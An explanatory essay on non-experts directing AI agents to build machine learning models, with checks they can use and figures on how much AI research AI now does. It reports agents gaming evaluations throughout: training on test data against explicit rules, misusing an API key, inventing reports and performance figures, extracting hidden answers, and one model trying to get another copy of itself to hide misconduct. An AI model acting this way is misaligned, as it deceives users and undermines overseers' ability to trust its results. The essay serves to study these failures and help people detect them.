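The judge was another AI agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex, that read the code from each run. It was told that a student had written the code and was asked to check whether any test data had gone into training and whether the final model came from the assigned base model. Some violations were easy to spot because the agents had labelled them. For example, MiniMax M2.5's code included the comment "Repeat the data multiple times to overfit to GPQA". Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have missed some violations and wrongly flagged other runs.

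At least one violation looks accidental. The function-calling benchmark is available online with a section called "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on that section. A novice who checked the agent's work would have seen that it had used the "train" section and been satisfied.

The API key was on the machine because some of the scoring needed it, and the instructions forbade any other use. About two and a half hours into the run, the agent noted that it wasn't allowed to use the key to generate data. Around hour seven, after several failed attempts at training, it used it for that anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the language model could still use. If so, a director could reduce the risk by repeating the rule during a long run.

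Rank and colleagues also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but their evidence is weak because it comes from one agent, which had the highest score and broke the rules most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and the judge flagged none of its runs.

How much a violation matters depends on what the person directing the agent wants to know. If Kimi K2.5 had given the dermatologist an existing model that worked on her patients and that she was allowed to use, she would have had no reason to complain. But that submission would not have shown whether the agent could train a model. A user's satisfaction is therefore weaker evidence about AI's abilities than about the product.

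Agents can also report results that don't exist. When Richter and colleagues set up their melanoma experiment, a fault in AIDE, one of their two agents, kept many of its scripts from running properly. Some runs ended without a working pipeline, yet AIDE still wrote final reports with invented summaries and performance figures. A doctor who read only the report could not have known that they were invented. The researchers repaired the software before collecting their results, and a current agent may be more likely to notice that nothing has run.

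Professional evaluators have trouble with cheating too. In June 2026 the nonprofit research group METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that did well on PostTrainBench. A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that task length is the time a person would need. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

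METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. The model's result depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts to cheat.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
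|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The usual rule may underrate the model, which could perhaps have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. Someone who checked only whether the tests passed would have got the highest figure, about 24 times the lowest. The dermatologist is in the same position if she sees only the agent's final score.

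### Checks that a non-expert can do

The simplest check is to use the model. For technical reasons, Richter and colleagues added to every request a sentence asking for a saved model and a function that takes a folder of new images and returns a probability of malignancy for each. A director should ask for something similar. If the agent can't supply a program that accepts a new photograph, the director has nothing to test, whatever results the agent reports. This check would have exposed AIDE's invented results in minutes.

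Trying the model on a few fresh cases reveals gross failures, but a handful of successes is weak evidence that it works. A test set that the agent never sees gives much stronger evidence. Before the dermatologist gives the agent her folder, she can pick some patients at random and move all their photographs and biopsy results to a drive the agent can't reach. When the agent has finished, she runs the model on these photographs and counts the errors. She needs no knowledge of machine learning beyond the advice to do this. The agent can't train on the hidden photographs, pick the version that happens to score best on them, or change how she counts the errors.

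The number of melanomas in the sealed set matters more than the number of photographs. If the set has 50 melanomas and the model finds 45, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The set also loses its value if she reports each score to the agent and asks for a better one, because she is then choosing the model by its score on that set. And testing on the set can't reveal a problem that all her photographs share, such as the ruler.

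The dermatologist can look for such a shortcut by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer. *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* describes an automated version of this test for language models that have to work out a rule from examples, such as "plants with purple leaves are toxic". Some models instead list which plants are toxic, which passes a simple check. The researchers then rename the plants and test again, and only a real rule still passes. The dermatologist can photograph the same mole with and without a ruler, or crop the ruler out. If the system's predicted probability of cancer jumps, she has found a fault that an accuracy score on her own collection would not have shown.

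A director can test a game-playing program by playing against it, but if she loses every game, she learns only that it is better than she is, and she may be a weak player. Matches against an existing program of known strength are more informative. If two players are equally good and there are no draws, each has only about a 2% chance of winning 15 or more games out of 20, so a score like that would suggest the new program is stronger. To test a simulated racing driver, she can ask to watch several laps on a track that wasn't used in training.

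She can also ask a second agent to audit the first, as Rank and colleagues did. Their judge worked from a page of instructions written by people who knew what to look for, whereas a novice may only be able to ask for "anything suspicious". But she can ask for evidence she can assess. If the auditor reports leakage, she can ask to see a training photograph and a test photograph of the same lesion, and check the claim herself.

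The auditor should be a different model from the agent that built the system, and that agent shouldn't be able to send the auditor messages. METR reports that the incidents OpenAI shared with it included GPT-5.6 Sol trying to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. A clean audit is weaker evidence than a successful sealed test, because the auditor may have missed something.

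Clear rules also help. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to state the rules in the prompt and close loopholes in the task, and METR believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. But some agents in PostTrainBench trained on the test data even though the prompt explicitly banned it, so putting the data out of reach is safer than telling the agent not to use it.

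| Question | What a non-expert can do | Where expertise helps |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a working model? | Run it on a new case | Hardly at all |
| Does the score hold for new cases? | Keep a sealed test set and count the errors | Spotting hidden links between cases; judging how many cases are enough |
| Does the model use a shortcut? | Alter one irrelevant detail and compare the outputs | Suspecting shortcuts people can't see, such as traces of a particular camera |
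| Did the agent follow the rules? | Ask a second agent for examples | Reading the code and settling disputed findings |
| Is the score plausible? | Compare it with published results | Knowing what the method and data should allow |

The last item in the table is hard to replace with a procedure. At the AI company Poolside, a model in training gained 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. It reached about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. According to Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the staff immediately suspected reward hacking because the model had not improved in the same way on other benchmarks. A newcomer might have taken the score as real progress. The staff were right, and the main exploit was easy to find.

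### Tools that guide beginners

Software could prompt some of this suspicion. Detjen and colleagues tested mlguide, a planning tool in which users describe their problem. It then ranks suitable methods and lists likely faults in the data, using rules drawn from the research literature. Participants planned an experiment for the doctored stroke data, first with any help they liked, including ChatGPT, and then with mlguide as well. Their average score for the overall plan rose from 5.67 to 7.78 points. The more experienced participants improved more, even though the tool is meant to replace experience.

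Participants' scores did not improve significantly on the quiz about specific methods. That quiz covered the choices that determine whether a model's measured performance can be trusted, including how to clean and split the data and which metric to use. Participants could apparently learn that a plan needs a validation step without learning which kind of validation suited these patients. Their confidence also changed little, from 4.72 to 4.94 on a seven-point scale, so the tool at least did not make them much more confident without improving their choices.

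A tool can also enforce good practice without teaching it. Detjen and colleagues' visual program for building experiments splits the data first, which prevents some forms of leakage even if the user has never heard of leakage. This seems more promising for the dermatologist than advice she has to interpret. But the researchers compared the program with a notebook only on workload, user experience and acceptance, so the study doesn't show whether beginners built sounder models with it. An early split also wouldn't remove the column on survival after a stroke. The user would still have to ask what each column means and when a doctor would know it.

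### Experts miss faults too

Experts often approve faulty work too, so it may seem unfair to hold novices to this standard. Three experts independently reviewed each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems, before OpenAI released it in 2024. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found faults in at least 59%. Even if all the remaining problems were sound, about one in six of the 500 would be faulty.

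Terminal-Bench 2.0 reports that each task received an average of three hours of human review and that an agent was also used to look for ways to cheat, but it acknowledges that flaws may remain. The PostTrainBench researchers missed a problem at first. According to the changelog on the benchmark's website, they repeated runs by five agents in March 2026 because some had edited the chat template, the fixed format in which a model receives its questions. In one such case, Gemini 3 Pro had mentioned the edit in its final message.

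These cases show that a system can fail even after an expert approves it. It would be unreasonable to dismiss the dermatologist's model just because no engineer has approved it, especially if it has passed a sealed test. Many professional projects lack such a test, and its result doesn't depend on who runs it.

None of these examples compares experts with novices, so they don't show that both are equally likely to catch a fault. Experienced engineers found the errors in SWE-bench Verified by reading the tests, which a novice could not have done. AI may narrow this gap. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor describes using Claude Opus 4.5 to audit Terminal-Bench 2.0 task by task, which would have taken a human reviewer weeks. But he already knew that a carefully reviewed benchmark could be wrong and was worth auditing.

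The director's lack of expertise matters less when she can easily see whether the system works. Anyone can see who won a chess game, and a dermatologist can check a model's diagnosis against a biopsy. But someone who asks an agent for a model that predicts which patients will have a stroke within ten years can't wait for the outcomes. She has to test it on old records, and somebody has to notice if one of the columns was filled in after the stroke, because that can make the model look more accurate than it is.

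## Why a success sets only a lower bound

Suppose the dermatologist's classifier passes her sealed test. She made none of the technical decisions, so the result also seems to be evidence about AI. The argument has five steps:

1. An agent produced a working trained system.
2. Its director supplied no machine learning expertise.
3. The AI, together with its harness and software libraries, therefore supplied the expertise that the work required.
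4. Better direction, more elicitation or a better model would not reduce what AI can contribute.
5. AI can therefore take on at least this part of a machine learning pipeline.

Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance out of a model through prompts, tools, computing time and repeated attempts. The conclusion is a lower bound, meaning that AI can do at least what it did for the dermatologist. It might be able to do only slightly more, or everything a research laboratory does.

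### Did the AI supply the expertise?

A reported success shows nothing until someone has checked it, because leaked test data or an invented report can make a failed project look successful. Even a sound test supports only claims about what it measured. For example, the programs for predicting preterm birth are good evidence that a language model can write valid analysis code, but not that it can build a predictor doctors could use.

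A success that relied on hidden expertise usually still supports a weaker conclusion, because we can subtract the steps that an expert took and credit the AI with the rest. In the pregnancy study, the prompts set the data split and the metric, so we can credit the AI with choosing the method and writing the code. On PostTrainBench, the agents also had to find the data, so their successes support a stronger claim about AI, even though no novice took part.

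Reports of individual successes seldom give enough detail for this subtraction. Usage records cover far more people. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work, but the company writes that it doesn't yet have full answers. Coding experience is also the wrong criterion here, since a statistician who has never written software may know a great deal about machine learning.

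The third step is to conclude, by elimination, that the AI supplied the expertise if the director didn't. But the expertise could have come from another source, such as older software. In 2019, clinicians were already using Google's AutoML service to train image classifiers without writing code. If an agent's classifier does no better than such a service would on the same photographs, the language model may have added little beyond a convenient way to make the request. The argument still holds, because it counts software libraries as part of the AI, but finding out what the language model contributed requires running the older service on the same data.

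A more common objection is that the language model only recalled a recipe. Tutorials on classifying skin lesions are easy to find, and the model was probably trained on many of them. This hardly matters to the dermatologist, because she lacked the recipe and the agent applied it to her photographs. An engineer would also have relied on much the same published knowledge. But an agent that succeeds by following a well-known recipe may fail on a problem that has no published recipe, so its success is weak evidence that it can do research. To separate recall from problem-solving, a tester could use unpublished data and choose a task on which the standard method does badly. Richter and colleagues took a small step in this direction by renaming and shuffling the columns of their data set.

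### Why better direction doesn't lower the bound

The fourth step sounds doubtful at first, because a better-informed director often leaves less to the AI. It holds because it concerns what AI can contribute, which is a maximum over all the ways of using it. Let c(d, e) be the share of the pipeline's decisions that an AI makes successfully when director d puts in elicitation effort e. The attainable share A is the largest value that any director and any amount of effort can achieve:

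A = max c(d, e), so c(novice, one request) ≤ A

An expert can send the novice's request word for word, so also allowing experts to direct the agent can't lower the best achievable result. Adding a new model can't lower it either, as long as the old one remains available.

The share that AI actually contributes can still fall. Imagine a melanoma pipeline with ten decisions. The dermatologist decides how to weigh missed melanomas against false alarms, and the agent makes the other nine decisions. An engineer working with the same agent might also choose the metric, split the data and pick the checkpoint, because she enjoys this work or doesn't trust the agent with it. The agent's share would then drop from 90% to 60%. The attainable share would still be at least 90%, because the dermatologist has already shown that the agent can make nine of the decisions.

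This reasoning holds only if the standard of success stays the same. If the dermatologist's model reaches an AUC of 0.85 and the engineer's reaches 0.92, the 90% applies to a model of the lower quality. For a hospital that requires 0.90, the dermatologist's project isn't a success, so it sets no bound. The engineer's three extra decisions may have been necessary to meet the higher standard.

A supposedly better set-up can also make individual runs worse. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored much lower on PostTrainBench in one harness than in another, and an expert can give bad advice. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any earlier public model, so a user who switches to a stronger model may get fewer honest successes. These cases affect what a particular user should expect, but they don't reduce what AI can do in its best configuration.

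A novice's success probably sets a loose lower bound on what agents can do, since a novice usually sends one request and accepts the first plausible answer. Expert workflows and a library of papers both raised agents' scores on PostTrainBench. New models can raise results faster still. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test that the company repeats with each release, in which Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is and don't carry over to real training, but the comparison between models is fair. Taken as the limit of AI's ability, the May 2025 result would have been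 too low by a factor of about 17 within a year.

Novices also don't have access to the strongest systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic had not released the models that contributed most to its recent research.

For the same reason, a novice's failure sets no upper bound. A can be high even when c(novice, one request) is low. Some of the failed programs in the pregnancy study might have worked if the language models had had a chance to correct them. A dermatologist whose agent stops after two hours with a poor model may have needed only to ask it to keep going. Other doctors would probably run into the same trouble, so her failure is still evidence about the product. To argue that AI cannot do a task, researchers would have to show that skilled people had tried hard and failed, with good tools and plenty of computing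 time. Even then, the finding would apply only to the models they tried.

### From one success to a reliable one

AI's "participation" in machine learning may mean any of three things. Capability is what AI can do at least once. Reliability is how often it succeeds when someone asks. Actual participation is how much of the real work it now does. A verified success under non-expert direction establishes a capability, but it provides very little information about reliability and none about actual participation.

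Statistics can put a number on "very little". Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds n times out of n is pⁿ. To find a lower bound with 95% confidence, we look for the value of p at which such a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

Any smaller p would make the record even less likely. The bound is one-sided because it excludes only low values of p.

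| Successes | Attempts | 95% lower bound on reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 9 | 10 | 61% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 299 | 99% |

(The row with a failure uses the same idea with a longer formula.) One success in one attempt is compatible with an agent that fails 19 times out of 20. Ten successes in ten attempts are much better evidence, but the agent could still be failing a quarter of the time. To claim 95% reliability with this confidence, a tester needs 59 successes in a row.

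The same calculation gives an upper bound from failures. If an agent fails ten times out of ten, its reliability is probably below 26% with that director, harness and model. Both bounds also assume that future attempts resemble the past ones. Building fifty-nine melanoma classifiers from the same folder would be strong evidence that the agent could build another from that folder, weaker evidence that it could do so from another hospital's photographs, and no evidence that it could train a simulated racing driver.

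An unreliable agent is much more of a problem for a director who can't tell its good models from its bad ones. The HumanEval run on PostTrainBench cost at most about $35. If an agent succeeded only one time in five at that price, a director could expect to pay about $175 for a working model, which a hospital could easily afford. But she would need to recognise the working model and have enough fresh cases to test each attempt.

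### Why published successes are weaker still

The table applies only if we see every attempt, and we rarely do, because people write about the runs that worked. Suppose 200 hobbyists ask an agent to train a game player, each with a 5% chance of success. About ten will succeed. If those ten post videos and the other 190 post nothing, a reader sees ten successes in ten attempts and might conclude that the agent succeeds at least 74% of the time, when the true rate is 5%.

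With enough people trying, even a very unreliable agent will produce a success. If each independent attempt has probability p of working, the chance that at least one of N attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1% and 300 people try, that chance is 95%. A selected success therefore doesn't support even the 5% in the table's first row. It shows only that p is greater than zero, which is enough for the five-step argument but not for a decision to rely on the agent.

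Companies also select their examples, and sometimes say so. OpenAI calls its case studies of scientists using GPT-5 "curated illustrations" and says they are not a systematic sample. An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how strongly selection can affect a success rate. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time. On 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic deliberately chose the first set to compare models with one another, and says it isn't a like-for-like comparison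 with people. A reader who saw only the 64% figure could easily conclude that Claude now has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

To measure reliability, researchers have to count attempts from the start. They could register the task, the request and the number of runs in advance, then publish all the results. PostTrainBench comes close to this for unattended agents, but none of the accounts of non-experts directing agents does.

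### How much AI research AI now does

Showing how much AI actually participates requires different evidence, because people may not use it for everything it can do and may use it for work it does badly. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure how much their own agents contribute to building new models.

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The figure counts lines that went into production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports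 a more recent figure from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September, though the filing may not count contributions in the same way as the earlier figure.

Writing 90% of the code is not the same as doing 90% of the research. If coding takes up a share q of researchers' time and AI makes it s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

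1 / ((1 − q) + q/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which *When AI builds itself* also mentions. If coding takes half the time, making it eight times faster makes the whole process about 1.8 times faster, and making it instantaneous only doubles the speed. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

The growth in the amount of code suggests that much of it isn't a direct substitute for earlier work. Thomas Kwa, in a personal analysis of Anthropic's figures that colleagues at METR dispute, points out that if the other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise even the output of code only by a limited factor, which is 1/(1 − q) in the formula. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the filing gives an average of more than 45 times for the third. To fit a strict bottleneck, these increases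 would require coding to have taken up at least 88% and 98% of engineers' time, respectively. It is more likely that engineers now ask for code they previously wouldn't have thought worth writing. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is closer to a measure of research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic used Slack messages and other work records to estimate that 26% of its AI research and development had reached AL4 in August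 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

At AL4, the human still leads the project in the ordinary sense of deciding what it is for. The dermatologist's project would also fit the AL4 definition, since she gives the agent a high-level prompt and supervises its work. The scale measures how the human and the AI divide the work, so it doesn't record whether the supervisor could spot a leaked test set.

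OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. An automated classifier rated whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and cases with an uncertain outcome were excluded. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An expert intern may need such help too, but successes that involved it don't show what the agent would have done alone.

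By November the company had more to report. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own.

| Kind of task | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These differences make the overall trend harder to interpret. Suppose a team gave agents only monitoring and this last kind of coding. If monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from about 36% to 57%, even if the agents had not improved at either job. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers choose to delegate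 may explain part of the increase, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Agents' seemingly finished work can also contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited all of them to people (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited every idea they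 named to people. Infobae adds that one researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long. These accounts rely on memory, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea that emerges from a long conversation.

Counting activity doesn't resolve the question either. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026) reports that in August, agents directed by Anthropic's employees worked six times as many hours as the employees did, yet agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The waiting could mean that agents often need help, or that each person runs more agents than they can answer. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up very little of the text its agents produced. But a decision about what to study may take one sentence, while the code that follows takes thousands of lines, so the amount of text is a poor measure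 of what the person or the agent contributed.

### Outside checks and expert surroundings

The companies report all these shares themselves, and both have commercial reasons to make their models look capable. Anthropic gave METR, an outside group, access to internal data and staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports that the investigation lasted 11 weeks and found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI, which mainly assisted human researchers who remained in control.

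In informal polls and interviews, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure is compatible with the 1.9 because it describes people's own work, while the 1.9 describes the company's progress on benchmarks. The gap still shows how much the answer can depend on the measure. METR's assessment is also seriously limited because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help others go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research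 but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Even a perfect measurement at these companies would not show how well agents work under a non-expert's direction, because the people who write the prompts, answer the agents' questions and reject bad results are among the most experienced in the field. Their workforce is also becoming more senior. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* (2026) reports that juniors' share of technical hires at Anthropic has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, and that hiring managers now stress autonomy and judgement over specific technical expertise.

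The companies' figures therefore describe how much work experts currently hand to AI. A novice might have to hand over more and get a worse result. Experts might hand over less than they could, because they want to keep the interesting decisions or because a mistake in a large training run is too expensive. The dermatologist can't infer from Anthropic's 26% how much of her own project an agent could lead, since the definition assumes a human supervisor, and Anthropic's supervisors can recognize a faulty experiment.

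## What research requires beyond building a trained system

The companies' figures are about research, but the dermatologist is building a familiar kind of system. Her project would become research if she found that the classifier did worse on dark skin, that the usual remedies didn't help, and that nobody had published one that worked.

### What a building task hands over

To find such a remedy, she would first need a question worth asking. "Why does the classifier fail on dark skin?" may have a dull answer, such as too few photographs, or someone may have answered it already. She would also need a metric that fits the question. The gap in AUC between skin tones is not enough on its own, because a method can close it by making the classifier worse on light skin. Then she would need to devise a method that nobody has written down, without knowing whether a good one exists.

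If a new method raised the score, she would need controls to rule out other explanations. For example, the new model might have had more photographs to learn from, or she might have spent longer tuning its settings. For a fair comparison, she would train both models on the same photographs, spend the same time tuning each, and repeat the training from several random starting points. Somebody would also have to judge whether the result matters, since a real gain on one hospital's photographs may be useless elsewhere.

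A typical building task supplies most of this in advance. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, define the tasks on which they train research agents as a set of four things:

T = (q, d, C, V)

Here q is the problem in words, d is the data, C is starter code with a working baseline, and V is a procedure that scores any submission. The agent only has to improve the score, but this can still be hard. GPT-5 attempted 555 such tasks up to 256 times each and never beat the starter code on 195 of them.

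GPT-5 also wrote these tasks. It proposed 1,000 topics, looked for matching public data, and wrote the code and the scoring. A language model can therefore produce something that looks like a research question with a metric. But Cai and colleagues accepted a task if it ran from start to finish and returned a finite score, and meeting those criteria doesn't show that anyone would want the answer.

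### Replicating a method and finding a better one

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them. The research repository RAGEN uses GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in Lütke's earlier script, to train a small language model to play it. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the repository's own code for up to 12 hours, and the trained model solved 17% of 512 new boards.

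Someone replicating this method has instructions to follow and a score to match. If the new player solves only 3% of the boards, something is wrong, and comparing the code with the original should reveal it. Someone looking for a better method has no such reference, so a score of 14% with a new idea could mean that the idea is bad, the code has a bug, or the training was too short.

Chi and colleagues asked agents to find a better method. In five of the 29 set-ups they tested, the agent's code produced a player that solved every board. These agents had replaced reinforcement learning with imitation by generating many boards, labelling every step with its optimal move, and training the language model to copy those moves. One also used DAgger, an established technique that lets the partly trained player move, then adds the correct move for each position it reaches to the training data.

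Training a model to imitate correct moves is a far better way to get a Sokoban player, and finding this approach took some understanding of the problem. But imitation is an old idea, and it works here because a program can calculate the right moves. Researchers who study how language models learn by acting mostly want methods for tasks where nobody can calculate them, and a perfect score achieved by imitation doesn't show that they have found one. The metric misses this difference because it only counts solved boards.

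### Changing how a model learns

The Sokoban task is one of ten in AI4AI-Bench. Each task begins with a frozen research repository that has its own starting model and training algorithm. The tasks cover different families of methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, machine unlearning (making a model forget chosen data) and pruning (removing many of a network's parameters).

An agent has four hours on one B300, a newer processor than the H100, to rewrite the code. In that time it can test ideas with a quick approximate measure any number of times. It submits only the source code. The researchers run that code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result with an evaluator the agent could not use. They also run the original code under the same conditions, so the benchmark supplies the main control.

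On the benchmark's scale, 0 is a model that has learned nothing useful, 0.1 is the repository's own algorithm, and 1 is the best value the metric can take. A submission that beats the original scores:

0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the distance from the original to the best value that it closes)

A Sokoban player that solves 55% of the boards has closed about 46% of the distance between 17% and 100%, so it scores 0.51.

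Across 290 attempts by six systems, the average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.191. In 124 attempts, the agent made the repository worse or submitted nothing usable. The Sokoban task strongly affects the averages, and without it Opus 5's score would fall to about 0.205.

These scores understate how well the agents did because the top of the scale is often unreachable. For pruning, a top score requires a perplexity of 1, which a model could reach only by predicting every word of a text with certainty. The best submissions reduced perplexity from the original code's 53.4 to 13.0 but scored only 0.42. No human researchers attempted the tasks, so the benchmark compares agents with published code rather than with the people who wrote it.

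Chi and colleagues had a language model sort 263 submissions by which parts of the training procedure the agents had altered. In 141 of them, the agent had changed only how training was run, for example its length, its settings or the choice of checkpoint. In the other 122, it had also changed how the model learns, for example by rewriting the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) or the rule for updating parameters. Those 122 submissions averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems changed how the model learns more often, so part of the difference may come from the systems themselves.

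The same pattern appears in autoresearch. Chi and colleagues cite a controlled comparison in which edits by autoresearch's agents behaved like a search over settings, which AutoML already offered, and did worse than two classical search programs.

The more ambitious submissions show diagnostic skill. In the pruning task, one agent's first attempt produced a very high perplexity of 572. The agent traced this to a step that overwrote the input of the network's first layer, which caused the pruning code to read data from the last layer instead. Its final version reached about 13, but only by adding two rounds of further training, which the original method does not use.

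In another task, an agent had to combine 72 trained image models into one. It built a tool that could test a combination in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190. It then optimized the proportions by gradient descent, and the result tied with that of a simpler method that selects models greedily.

### Agents that outperformed researchers' ideas

Agents have done better where a trial takes half an hour and returns a reliable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in other language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The study appears on Anthropic's blog under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

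For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five went through the following steps many times:

1. It read the survey and the results so far, and chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring agent checked the code for forbidden shortcuts.
4. The method trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
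5. A separate program scored the model, and the agent shared the result with the others.

The program scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

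The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods that the researchers selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended conversations with an automated auditor, the improvement held for almost every failure. These results make it unlikely that the agents merely fitted their methods to the benchmarks.

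For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Each had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had published on one of the failures. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the team implemented and tested each one. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the agents could repeatedly revise their ideas after seeing results and the researchers could not. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A first test might have shown the researchers what to fix. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it, just as it inflates the best score among 100 equally good classifiers. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more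 time and resources, might also have had stronger ideas.

In the same study, the team compared 30 new runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to the scores. For this kind of task, an expert's suggestion about what to try seems to add little. All the runs still depended on experts for the choice of failures, the benchmarks and the harness.

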